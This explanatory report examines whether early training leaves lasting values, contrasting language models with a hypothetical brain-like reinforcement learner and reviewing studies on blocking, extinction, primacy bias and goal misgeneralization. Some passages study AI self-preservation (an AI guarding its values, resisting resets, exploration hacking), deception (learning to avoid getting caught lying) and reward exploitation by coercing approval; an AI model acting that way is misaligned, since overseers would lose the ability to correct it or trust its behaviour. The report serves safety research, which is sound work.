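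*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) reviews experiments published in 2024 in which some implanted conditional behaviors survived standard safety training.

Such results show that safety training can fail to remove a behavior, but not how often ordinary training produces such behavior or whether it would be as hard to remove. Researchers who implant a behavior can choose a clear condition for it and train the model until it reliably shows the behavior under that condition. A tendency learned from scattered web text would probably be weaker and appear in many situations, including some that safety training covers.

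A behavior that appears only under a certain condition can also survive if later training never presents that condition, because gradient updates then do little to change the weights responsible. Its survival may be due to that omission, regardless of how early the model learned it.

The persistence of an implanted behavior through safety training also doesn't show that reversing the order would change the outcome. The behavior might be just as common if the safety training had come first or if researchers had mixed the two datasets.

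### Cases of removal

Later training sometimes erases earlier behavior. In Luo and colleagues' longest runs, the models eventually became worse at using the deleted synonyms to predict other tokens, so they had lost some of their ability to use those words as well as the habit of producing them. A researcher who tested the same model earlier in the run would have concluded that the behavior was only suppressed.

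In Lu and colleagues' experiment, later training on web text removed the latent imprint left by training on safety text. This is better evidence of removal than a change in current behavior would be, because DPO, the test that had revealed the imprint, no longer revealed it.

It is less certain whether later training erased or covered earlier behavior in Acikgoz and colleagues' mathematics models. Distillation removed most of the accuracy that a student model had gained from reinforcement learning, but nobody tested whether the student could relearn it faster.

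Later training can also erase an early behavior without undoing the damage that learning it caused. Harwani and Zheng found this in narrow image networks trained first on random labels.

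## Where order enters in a brain-like reinforcement learner

A brain-like reinforcement learner would choose many of its own experiences, so early ones could determine which later ones it has at all.

### Byrnes's model

The idea of such a learner comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. He calls it brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental task people can). In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he classes it as a not-yet-invented form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. "Model-based" means the system predicts where a plan will lead before acting on it. "Actor-critic" means one part produces plans and another estimates how good they are. Byrnes expects its safety problems to resemble those of MuZero, a program that learned to play chess, Go and Atari games, more than those of a language model.

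*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes two learning processes that run throughout life. One improves the world model by comparing its predictions with sensory input. The other adjusts the value function to match the reward function's scores. Suppose a woman hears that her favorite restaurant now closes at nine. Her world model changes, and she may set out earlier, but she likes the food as much as before. If she eats there and falls ill, her value function changes too, and the thought of eating there may become unpleasant.

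The value function starts out random, and only the reward scores for events that actually happen can correct it. As Byrnes explains in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the learner can't query the reward function about imagined events.

Byrnes locates the brain's reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He suggests in *Reward Is Not Enough* that these regions do more or less no learning, since a system that learned to maximize a score it also calculated could award itself high scores. Programmers would write an AI's reward function, and *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* describes it as a slot in the source code where they could put whatever they wanted.

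An essay in the magazine Asterisk supports the general picture but calls the theory "far from validated in its details". It notes that the hypothalamus and brainstem change somewhat during life, though much less than the cortex. It cites a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in these regions and the midbrain. That would make sense if evolution had built a complicated set of rewards there, but these regions also control breathing, sleep and many reflexes, so the finding is only indirect evidence.

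The rule is fixed, but the score it gives an event can change. For example, salty food scores higher when the body is short of salt. Some of the rule's inputs are learned predictions, such as whether a plan will lead to eating, so the scores that train the value function depend partly on earlier learning.

### The value update

Byrnes describes the process that adjusts the value function as temporal-difference (TD) learning or something like it, without committing to a formula. The textbook version is

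V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here s is the current situation, and V(s) is the learner's estimate of how much reward will follow. r is the reward that arrives next, and s′ is the situation that comes after. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count less than immediate ones. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

The expression in brackets is the reward prediction error, the gap between what the learner expected and what it now has reason to expect. Suppose V(s) is 2, the reward is 1, the next situation has an estimated value of 3, and γ is 0.9. The reward plus the discounted estimate is 3.7, so the error is 1.7. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises from 2 to 2.17. The responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel this error.

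In a textbook problem, s might be a square on a game board. In Byrnes's model, it is closer to a thought, made up of the concepts active at the time, and those concepts get the credit or blame for the error. He discusses how this can go wrong in *The technical alignment problem* (revised in 2026), a chapter of his online series about brain-like AGI. For example, if Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, the victim will become wary of Jessa.

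### Why order might not matter

Reinforcement learning theory includes a strong result against lasting order effects. It concerns Q-learning, a form of TD learning that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The learner is "tabular" if every estimate has its own cell in a table, so that changing one leaves the others alone.

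In 1992, Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that tabular Q-learning converges to the correct values, whatever the learner's early experiences. The result holds when the world has a finite number of states and actions, its rules do not change, and the learner keeps trying every action in every state forever. For each pair of state and action, the learning rates must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

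The condition on learning rates prevents the oldest or newest experience from having a permanent advantage. If the rates were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they would add up to only 1, and an estimate would always keep about 29% of its starting value. If the rate stayed constant, the latest rewards would always count for more. For example, with a rate of 0.5 and no later states to consider, an estimate that starts at 0 ends at 0.25 after rewards of 1 and then 0, but at 0.5 after rewards of 0 and then 1. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets the condition and, with no later states, makes the estimate a plain average of the rewards, which is the same in any order.

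This resembles the result for linear models, where forgetting fades if training keeps returning to every task. But the theorem describes what happens in the limit, and two learners with different histories could disagree for a very long time first. A brain-like learner would also break most of its conditions:

| What the theorem requires | What a brain-like learner does |
|---|---|
| Keep trying every action in every state | Avoids what it expects to dislike, and can't repeat some actions |
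| Shrink the learning rates, but not too fast | Keeps learning for life, at rates that may depend on the situation |
| Keep a separate estimate for each state and action | Shares concepts between situations, so one experience changes many estimates |
| Work with a fixed set of states | Adds new concepts and revises old ones |

The changing concepts create a separate order effect, because credit can only go to concepts the learner already has, and at the start it has none. Someone who knows about the twins before the punch might check which one is standing there, while someone who hears about them afterward may understand the mistake and still flinch when Jessa walks in.

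Learning rates that depend on the situation can protect early lessons. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes proposes that people learn compassion from encounters with other people and that this learning pauses when nobody else is there. If so, getting away with harming someone far away would not gradually teach a person to stop caring. Asterisk describes a somewhat similar mechanism in songbirds. When a young bird practices alone, its dopamine neurons signal how close each note comes to its tutor's song, but when it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. What a learner takes from an experience may therefore depend on the situation as well as the timing.

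### A learner that chooses its own data

A small example shows how much the requirement to keep trying everything matters. A learner chooses repeatedly between option A, which always gives a reward of 0.1, and option B, which repeats a cycle of one −1 and three +1s in some fixed order. Its estimates for both options start at 0, and it tries B first. From then on, it estimates each option's value by averaging the rewards it has seen from that option, and picks the option with the higher estimate.

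If the −1 comes first, B's estimate drops to −1. A's estimate is still 0, so the learner tries A, receives 0.1, and never tries B again. If the −1 comes last, B's estimate stays at 1 for three tries and then drops to 0.5, which is still higher than A's.

| Position of the −1 | B's estimate after each try | What the learner does next |
|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | Abandons B for good |
| Second | 1, 0 | Faces a tie; if it tries A, it abandons B for good |
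| Third | 1, 1, 0.33 | Stays with B |
| Last | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | Stays with B |

B's average reward is 0.5, so the learner that leaves it gives up an average of 0.4 on every later choice. The error comes from leaving B early, not from the learner's arithmetic. A learner that had to collect all four rewards would arrive at 0.5 whatever their order.

These learners end up with different data, so the difference between them is not strictly a pure order effect. One sees a single payment from B and the other sees at least four, although the payments B would have made are the same for both. A small change in order leads to a large change in exposure, which is the factor language-model researchers try hardest to hold constant. For a learner that acts, holding exposure constant would remove the process that makes early experience so important.

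The example also shows that the effects of early bad luck last longer than those of early good luck. Suppose B were a poor option that gave rewards of +1 once and −1 three times. After a lucky start, the learner would keep choosing B only until the losses lowered its estimate. A learner that underrates an option avoids it, and so doesn't get the evidence that would correct the mistake. Jerker Denrell and James March, who study learning in organizations, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove won't sit on a cold one.

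Occasional random choices would correct the learner's mistake in this example. After a first payment of −1, the learner needs two payments of +1 from B to raise its estimate to 0 and then to 0.33, above A's 0.1. If it chooses at random 10% of the time, it will pick B 5% of the time, so getting those two payments takes about 40 choices on average. The risk is acceptable when the worst outcome is losing one point, but not when a wrong choice could be fatal, as with eating an unknown mushroom.

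A brain-like learner could also use its world model to recover from an unlucky start. It might hear from others that B usually gives a high reward, or work out that a single reward is weak evidence, and try B again on purpose. In Byrnes's account, such knowledge doesn't change the value function directly, but it can change decisions, because the learner also considers where a plan is likely to lead. How often this would happen in a real system is unknown, and researchers have found a primacy bias even in artificial agents that explore at random.

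### Blocking

The two-option learner goes wrong because it stops collecting data. Two learners that have the same experiences in different orders can also learn different things, if those experiences share features. Psychologists first studied this in animals that learned to predict a shock or food from signals such as lights and sounds.

The standard account is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In a simple form, it is

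ΔV = α(λ − ΣV).

V is how strongly one cue predicts the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V after a trial. λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. ΣV is the sum of V for all the cues that are present, and only those cues have their V updated. The rule works like the TD update without later situations, and like gradient descent in the two-weight model.

Suppose cue A repeatedly comes before a shock until the animal fully expects the shock, so A's value reaches 1. Cues A and B then appear together before the same shock. Their total prediction is already 1, so the error is zero and B stays at 0. Psychologists call this blocking. In the opposite order, A and B start together, and each rises to 0.5. A then appears before the shock without B and rises to 1, while B, which is absent, keeps its 0.5.

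| Trials | Final value of A | Final value of B |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, then A with B | 1 | 0 |
| A with B, then A alone | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both kinds mixed | 1 | 0 |

This is an order effect in the strict sense, though it may not be permanent. If A and B appeared together again after the second sequence, their total prediction of 1.5 would be too high, so both values would start to fall.

In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin tested this on rats that had learned to press a bar for food. A rat that expects a shock presses less, so Kamin compared the pressing during a signal with the pressing just before it. On his scale, 0.5 means the signal made no difference and 0 means the rat stopped pressing. One group had 16 trials in which a noise came before a shock, then 8 in which the noise and a light together came before the shock. Another group had the same trials in the opposite order. A third had only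 the 8 trials with both signals.

When Kamin then presented the light alone, the noise-first group scored 0.45, meaning these rats barely reacted to it. The group trained in the opposite order scored 0.25, and the group given only the combined trials scored 0.05. Recency can't explain why the noise-first rats learned so little about the light, because their most recent trials included it.

Blocking may be less dependable than textbooks suggest. In 2016, Maes and colleagues reported that they had failed to find it in 15 experiments, even though their methods closely matched those of published studies. They suspected that journals had been more willing to publish the successes. Blocking probably occurs, but predictions about AI shouldn't depend on it appearing whenever one signal comes before another.

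Kamin's score of 0.25 is also a complication, because under the Rescorla-Wagner rule the extra trials with noise alone shouldn't affect the value of an absent light. Those rats should have feared the light as much as the third group did. They may have forgotten some of their fear over the extra days. But later experiments showed that people do lower their estimate of B after learning that A is enough to produce the outcome, an effect called backward blocking. Researchers have found this effect harder to show in animals, especially when the outcome is as important as a shock.

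Backward blocking makes order matter less. A learner that remembers earlier trials can reinterpret them in light of later ones, and a learner that weighed all its evidence perfectly would reach the same conclusion in any order. A brain-like learner's world model might be good at this kind of reinterpretation. But if prediction errors update the value function only for the concepts active at the time, the learner could come to believe that B was irrelevant and still dislike it.

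Byrnes gives blocking a role in how values form. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* he calls it "Finders Keepers", because the first concept that predicts a reward well keeps the credit for it. For example, a child learns that eating candy is rewarding, and years later learns that certain brain signals accompany eating it. By then candy already predicts the reward, so no prediction error is left to make the child want the brain signals themselves.

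This matters for wireheading, in which an AI pursues its own reward signal instead of what its designers meant to reward. Under the simple rule, an AI that learned about candy before the reward signal would place no value on the signal, while one that learned about both at the same time would value them equally. Byrnes mentions two other influences. Credit may go mainly to whatever comes just before the surprise, and the learner may be biased toward simple sensory concepts over abstract ones. Both could matter more than the order in which the AI learns the concepts.

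The first adequate concept an AI learns isn't always the one its designer wants. Suppose programmers catch and punish every lie an AI tells during training. "Lying" and "getting caught lying" then predict the punishment equally well. Byrnes suspects that the AI would learn to avoid getting caught first, because that concept connects more directly to how the other person reacts. If he is right, blocking would leave little prediction error from which to learn that lying itself is bad. The two concepts would lead to different behavior only when the AI had a chance to lie without being caught.

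### Extinction and the return of old responses

In extinction, an animal that has learned to expect a shock after a tone hears the tone repeatedly without the shock, and its fear fades. If the tone is the only cue, the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that V falls from 1 to 0. This would be erasure in the previous section's terms, because the animal would be left as if it had never learned the connection.

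But extinguished responses often come back, so some of the original learning must have survived. Ivan Pavlov found that they could return after a rest, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. They can also return when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened (renewal), or after it receives a few shocks without any signal (reinstatement). An animal may also relearn an extinguished response faster than it first learned it.

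The simple rule can account for renewal if the room counts as a cue. Suppose a rat learns to fear a tone in one room, giving the tone a value of 1, and then undergoes extinction in a second room whose value starts at 0. The two values add up to a prediction of 1 when the correct prediction is 0, so both fall equally, to 0.5 for the tone and −0.5 for the room. They now cancel, so the rat is calm in the second room, but half of its fear returns when it hears the tone elsewhere. The two-weight model kept half of what it had learned first for the same reason. The rule doesn't explain why fear also returns in the second room after a rest, so time must matter in some other way.

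Order matters here because what an animal learns first seems to generalize more widely than later corrections. In many experiments, the original fear carries over to new places fairly well, while extinction depends more on where it happened. Harmless experience that comes first also has more effect than the rule predicts. If an animal hears a tone many times before any shock, the prediction error is always zero and nothing should change. Yet the animal is usually slower to learn to fear the tone when the shocks begin, an effect psychologists call latent inhibition.

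If an AI learned this way, good behavior in the training environment would be weak evidence that an earlier tendency was gone. Testing the AI in other environments and after a delay would give stronger evidence. But the animal experiments mostly concern simple responses such as freezing or salivating, and it is uncertain whether a value like honesty would follow the same pattern.

Some learned fears hardly extinguish at all. Byrnes discusses these in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, drawing on Scott Alexander's 2021 essay about "trapped priors". If the thought of a spider makes someone's heart race, the racing heart may act as the signal that trains the brain's prediction of fear. Suppose the brain predicts a fear of 0.8 and thereby produces a fear of 0.8. The prediction error is then zero, so the person learns nothing from a harmless spider. Thousands of harmless encounters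 might not help, and the person may need carefully designed exposure therapy.

In this case, early experience has changed the teaching signal. The Q-learning theorem gives no guarantee here, because the learner doesn't receive a score independent of that experience, however often it returns to the situation.

### Values that protect themselves

So far the learner has preserved its early values by accident, but a learner that understood how its values change could preserve them on purpose. Byrnes gives himself as an example: "I have always deliberately avoided smoking cigarettes, because I don't want to get addicted." He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, calls something similar exploration hacking.

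The argument depends on which values the learner uses to judge a plan. Suppose an AI cares about cataloging a library and gives each finished page a value of 1. It has never played a certain video game and gives an hour of play a value of 0. Its world model predicts that a single session would raise the value of an hour of play to 3, and that it would then play for 1,000 hours instead of finishing 1,000 pages. By its later values, those hours would be worth 3,000. But the AI chooses before playing, using its current values, which give the pages a total of 1,000 and the game 0, so it declines.

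If the AI had played the game before it understood how experience could change it, it would have come to value playing, and might then have avoided anything likely to restore its interest in cataloging. The same AI in the same world could therefore end up protecting either value. As with the two options, the AI's possible histories soon diverge, because in one it has the experience and in the other it refuses it. But more random exploration is not an easy remedy here, because the AI has a reason to resist it.

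Besides the indirect method of avoidance, an AI might edit its own learning rates or build a successor with a different rule for updating its desires. *The technical alignment problem* suggests that even an AI that couldn't change its code might influence which concepts get credit by controlling what it thinks about when a reward arrives.

Byrnes regards this kind of goal protection as a strong default for any AI that cares about the distant future. He compares such an AI to a man partway through a years-long campaign for nuclear disarmament who turns down a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is, because he would then stop campaigning. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the principle that very different goals give an AI similar reasons to do certain things, such as keeping its goals unchanged.

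Byrnes acknowledges an obvious objection, which is that people are intelligent and self-aware but don't always protect every value. We fear indoctrination, but we often welcome the changes in our values that come with age and think of them as growing wiser. He notes that a cynic might call this rationalization, since we have no choice about it. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he says he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. A brain-like AI might likewise guard some values and let others drift.

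An agent that wants to keep a value may also fail to keep it. Byrnes (2023) argues in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* that an AI that valued human flourishing wouldn't trick itself into believing that people were flourishing when they weren't, because it would judge that plan by its current values. Similarly, someone who thinks the moon is wonderful wouldn't arrange to mistake a paper circle on the ceiling for it. A reader replied that humans fail at this all the time. People do deceive themselves, and many smokers knew about addiction before they started. An AI with better foresight and access to its own code might fail less often, but nobody has built one, so the argument rests on reasoning and human analogies.

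Another objection, from a commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, is that people learn much of their morality from culture and reasoning and only later come to feel it. For most of history, people lived alongside slavery and saw the suffering it caused without objecting, so innate compassion alone can't have produced the modern view of slavery. If that's right, a learner could avoid every experience it considered corrupting and still change its values by reading or thinking, so its early values would be less secure than the cigarette example suggests.

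Whether self-protection is good depends on the AI's values when it becomes capable of it. Byrnes describes a handoff between two stages of training. Early on, the AI's values are unreliable, but it isn't competent enough to interfere with the process that changes them. It must already be corrigible by the time it can interfere, meaning that it accepts and supports correction by its developers. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, he calls the gap between these stages the "Fraught Valley" and suggests narrowing it by teaching the concepts needed for corrigibility early and self-awareness late. He is proposing to use training order deliberately, but says he has no worked-out plan for doing it.

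The resulting values would be hard to predict because, as Byrnes points out, the desires an AI locks in would depend on which ones it acquired earlier, and so perhaps on quirks of its training environment or even its random seed. He considers this a minor problem compared with the risk that an AI whose values have stopped updating might apply vague concepts, such as "human flourishing", in strange ways to unforeseen situations.

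More updating would reduce the influence of early experience, because two AIs with different histories should become more alike as their value functions come closer to matching the reward function. Byrnes thinks the danger is that both should also come to exploit mistakes in the reward function. If the reward depends on human approval, for example, an AI could raise its score by forcing people to approve. He thinks stopping all updates at a fixed time is too crude, because the AI may have learned the wrong value from the start. He prefers to block only certain updates, but doesn't claim to know how to choose them.

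## How far the language-model findings carry over to brain-like learners

Nobody has built a brain-like learner, so any claim about order effects in one is a prediction. A reasonable way to predict them is to compare a brain-like learner with language models on each property that produces order effects in language models. Results from artificial reinforcement learning agents, the most similar systems that exist, can then partly test these predictions.

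### Six differences between the learners

| Property | Language model | Brain-like learner | Expected change in order effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of behavior | Imitation of text, later reward | Reward | Weaker for text that describes behavior |
| Choice of data | Mostly the developer's | Largely the learner's own | Stronger |
| Timetable | Separate stages | Continual learning | Weaker if situations recur |
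| Training signal | Changes between stages | One fixed reward function | Weaker for whatever the function scores |
| Location of values | Same weights as everything else | Separate value function | Values survive unrelated learning better |
| Old experience | Rarely returns | May return through replay | Less forgetting, perhaps more influence for early experience |

Pretraining makes a language model produce the text it predicts, so training on documents about a deceptive AI directly raises the probability of deceptive words. Byrnes argues that brains separate predicting something from wanting it. Someone who reads about a swindler gets better at predicting swindlers, but copies one only if they want to. In a brain-like learner, the documents that Tice and colleagues used would mainly change the world model. They could still affect the value function indirectly, for instance by supplying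 concepts that later get credit for a reward.

Training order should matter more when a learner controls its own data, because a learner with an unlucky start may avoid the evidence that would correct it. Language models differ from such learners only in degree, since reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) describes how a model that overfits early (learns a few examples too closely) then writes poorer answers, which become its training data.

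Continual learning and a fixed reward function should both weaken order effects. In the two-weight model, alternating between the tasks led to the same weights whichever task came first. Developers who reward refusals in one stage and helpfulness in the next are changing the reward function, whereas a fixed one that punished harmful help would keep punishing it. But a reward function can only correct behavior that it scores. If it punishes only the lies that someone catches, further punishment may just make the learner better at hiding its lies.

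A brain-like learner's separate value function should partly protect its values from unrelated learning. In Sam and colleagues' experiments, one pass of training on school mathematics made some language models much less safe, but a brain-like learner studying arithmetic would mostly update its world model rather than its value function. The protection is incomplete because values attach to the world model's concepts, which also change.

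*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a design that could further limit the influence of training history. Dozens of learned predictions, such as whether a plan will lead to eating, feed into a simple formula that scores the plan. Supervisors could redirect the AI immediately by changing the formula, whatever order it had learned things in. Byrnes says he has no specific plan for building this.

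Many reinforcement learning programs store past experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, and the brain's hippocampus replays earlier patterns of activity during rest and sleep. Replay reduces forgetting, as mixing two tasks does, but if the buffer keeps everything, the program uses early experiences more often than later ones. Suppose a program stores one experience per step and then trains on one stored experience chosen at random. Over a million steps, it will use the experience from step 1,000 about 6.9 times on average (the natural logarithm of 1,000,000/1,000) and the one from step 500,000 about 0.7 times.

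### Primacy bias

The best-known evidence that early experience can harm a reinforcement learner comes from *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022), which defines primacy bias as overfitting to initial experiences in a way that damages later learning.

Their most extreme experiment used a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. The learning program, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), normally makes one update per step. In the experimental condition, it collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them, and then went back to normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new steps. Nikishin and colleagues concede that nobody would train an agent this way in practice, but they found similar problems with far fewer updates.

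An agent trained with nine updates per step performed badly. Poor agents collect poor data, so the researchers tested whether the data was the cause by giving the agent's stored experiences to a new agent with the same settings but a fresh network. The new agent improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. The data had therefore been good enough to learn from, but the failing agent's network could no longer make use of it.

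This is close to an experiment on training order, because the new agent had the whole collection available from the start, whereas the failing agent had trained heavily on the early part before the rest existed. It doesn't isolate order, though, since the failing agent had also made more updates on its early experiences and the new agent later collected fresh data.

To address this, Nikishin and colleagues propose periodically resetting some or all of the network's layers to random values while keeping the replay buffer. For SAC, they reset the whole network every 200,000 steps, and its average score across a set of simulated control tasks rose from 501 to 656. For a program that plays Atari games, they reset only the last of five layers every 20,000 steps, and the score rose from 0.380 to 0.478. Performance fell after each reset but usually recovered quickly. Periodically emptying the buffer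 seriously hurt performance. Resets helped most when the program made many updates per step, which fits the idea that overuse of early data causes the problem.

An active reward function may not correct early mistakes. In one case, an agent had to swing a pole upright and got a reward only when it succeeded. About 2% of its attempts reached the goal, so the reward function was working and the buffer contained rewards, yet the agent made no progress. With resets, it learned the task almost perfectly. Its early learning had evidently left the value network in a state that further rewards couldn't correct.

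Developers could in principle do the same with a brain-like learner by wiping its value function, keeping its world model, and having it relearn values from stored rewards. The new value function would still depend on experiences the learner had chosen using the old one. An AI that wanted to protect its values would also have a reason to resist the reset.

How likely a brain-like learner is to need this depends on its learning algorithm. People keep learning for decades, so the brain seems to avoid the catastrophic version of the problem, though milder versions may still occur. Nikishin and colleagues cite work on critical periods in language learning and a 2013 study in which the outcomes of people's first experiences had a large and lasting effect on their later choices. Greater size might help, since Harwani and Zheng found that the damage from early data nearly disappeared in wide image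 networks, but those networks didn't choose their own data.

Newer agents still have this problem. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) treats primacy bias as an obstacle when an agent trains on a growing store of experience. *FIRE* (2026) compares several ways of reinitializing a network and notes that one recent SAC design could not go beyond one update per step without resets.

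Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for primacy bias in reinforcement learning that follows pretraining in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They trained an image network on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, then used GRPO to reward correct answers. They measured coverage, the share of images the network classified correctly at least once in several attempts. Coverage fell during reinforcement learning in the pretrained network but not in one that started from random weights.

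The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits and the fewer of its weights changed. Rewarding the network mainly for rare digits helped at first, but coverage later fell as it forgot the common ones. In language models, training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones and barely changed the models' internal features.

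A brain-like learner would have no imitation stage to cause this, since its value function starts out random. But its early experience could have the same effect if the features it built then were the easiest to reuse.

All of these studies measure how well a system performs, not what it values. A robot that never learns to run, for example, hasn't acquired a different goal. Primacy bias is therefore good evidence that early training can prevent later correction, but it isn't evidence of which values would survive.

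### When training leaves the goal open

An agent can reveal what it values when it competently pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

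The reward function had been correct throughout. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent's experience didn't distinguish the two goals. Something similar happened when the researchers trained an agent to open chests in levels with few keys. In levels with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect them all, even though half were useless.

What the agent learns in such cases depends on the setup. One agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. In other mazes, shape usually mattered more.

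Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere. Neither result tests the effect of training order, because the varied levels were available throughout training. Introducing the same 2% later might help less if the agent had already learned to run right.

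Rare clarifying experiences can also have too little influence. Suppose one level in 1,000 separates two goals, and an agent with the wrong goal scores nothing there. It still gets 99.9% of the maximum reward on average, so training puts little pressure on it to change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes concentrating training on the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Its theoretical analysis concludes that goal misgeneralization can persist when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when training minimizes this worst shortfall. In practice, the method made agents in simple grid worlds more robust but did not eliminate the problem. An agent that protects its values would do the reverse, avoiding the situations that could expose a wrong goal.

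Continued learning may help even without further reward. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent kept learning in the test levels without reward information and generalized to the coin. Its learning algorithm was designed to extrapolate concepts to new situations, so ordinary continual learning might not produce the same result.

Langosco and colleagues also examined their CoinRun agent's critic, the separate function that estimates value. It gave high scores to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The actor, which chooses moves, had learned something different. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, moving away from the place the critic rated highest.

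The mismatch may matter less in a brain-like learner. In the CoinRun agent, the critic only guides training, whereas in Byrnes's model the value function evaluates each plan before the learner acts. But this also makes an error in the value function more serious, and the CoinRun critic had one even though the reward function was correct.

Extra checks on plans won't necessarily catch an agent that has learned to head for the end of a CoinRun level instead of the coin. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents in which a separate estimator can reject badly chosen targets. The estimator checks, among other things, whether the agent can reach a target, and the end of the level would pass that check.

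### Agents trained on two goals in turn

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide the closest available test of whether early values persist. They trained agents to navigate small mazes to an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal, and others on one goal and then another, for 3 million steps each. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs of objects.

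The agents had fairly consistent preferences. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent chose more often in about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores. The preferences also reflected both stages of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds, while an agent trained only on the cross did not.

When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first could also block learning about the second. An agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order of the goals could substantially change the final preferences. Brown and Young found no strong order effects when the goals shared no features.

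They explain this with a model much like the Rescorla-Wagner rule. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the current goal's features until the sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 1, every feature starts at 0, and all features learn at the same speed. Training on a red diamond takes red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross is then worth 0.5, so training on it next adds the other 0.5, which takes red to 0.75 and cross to 0.25. Diamond stays at 0.5. In the opposite order, cross ends at 0.5 and diamond at 0.25. If the two goals are instead a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no features, all four features end at 0.5 in either order.

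Overlap also mattered in linear regression, where orthogonal tasks could be learned in any order. Here, though, the shape that came first has the advantage.

Brown and Young also measured how much the order of training helps to predict an agent's preferences. They fitted several versions of their model and compared the prediction error, where lower is better. In the second column, the models had been fitted only to agents with one goal and had to predict agents with two:

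| What the prediction uses | Error, all agents | Error, fitted on one goal and tested on two |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Every stage, ignoring order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Every stage, in order | 0.151 | 0.185 |

Knowing about the first stage helped a great deal, but knowing that it came first added very little across all the agents, and somewhat more in the harder test. Most of what these agents kept from early training was persistence, which they might have had whichever goal came first. However, the averages include agents with one goal and agents whose goals had nothing in common, for which order should hardly matter. Brown and Young add that their model may not fully capture the order effects.

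The experiment has other limits. Each agent had only one random seed, all used the same algorithm and type of network, and a maze object is very different from a value like honesty. More importantly for the comparison with brain-like learners, the reward changed between stages. The agents without distracting objects also never met their old goal during the second stage, so they could not learn that it no longer earned a reward. A goal that persists under these conditions resembles the unused third weight in the linear model. When Brown and Young's model includes a second, unrewarded object in the maze, training lowers that object's value, which is the kind of correction a continuing reward would provide.

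Scores during training wouldn't have shown any of this. Some agents' performance didn't drop when the goal changed, because the new object had a feature they already preferred. An observer could easily have concluded that these agents had cleanly swapped the old goal for the new one.

### The case for correction

The argument that persistence in language models is weak evidence about brain-like learners is based on a difference in how the two are trained. Old behavior often survives in a language model because later training doesn't affect it, or fades because the training signal has changed. A brain-like learner would have the same reward function throughout its life, and each disappointment would lower a value estimate that was too high.

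In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes pictures an agent that plans according to its desires and a little demon that edits those desires to match the reward. The demon understands nothing about the world, but it never stops editing, so two learners whose early experiences differed should come to want similar things after enough further experience.

Supporters of this view can cite Q-learning, which converges to the correct values from any starting values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. They can also cite the CoinRun result, in which a small share of levels that clarified the intended goal was enough to change the goal the agent learned. And they can reasonably argue that a brain-like learner lacks the imitation stage through which text about AI directly shapes a language model's behavior.

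Most of these premises come from Byrnes, but he doesn't conclude that early learning is unimportant. He also worries that too much correction would itself be harmful.

### The case for early learning

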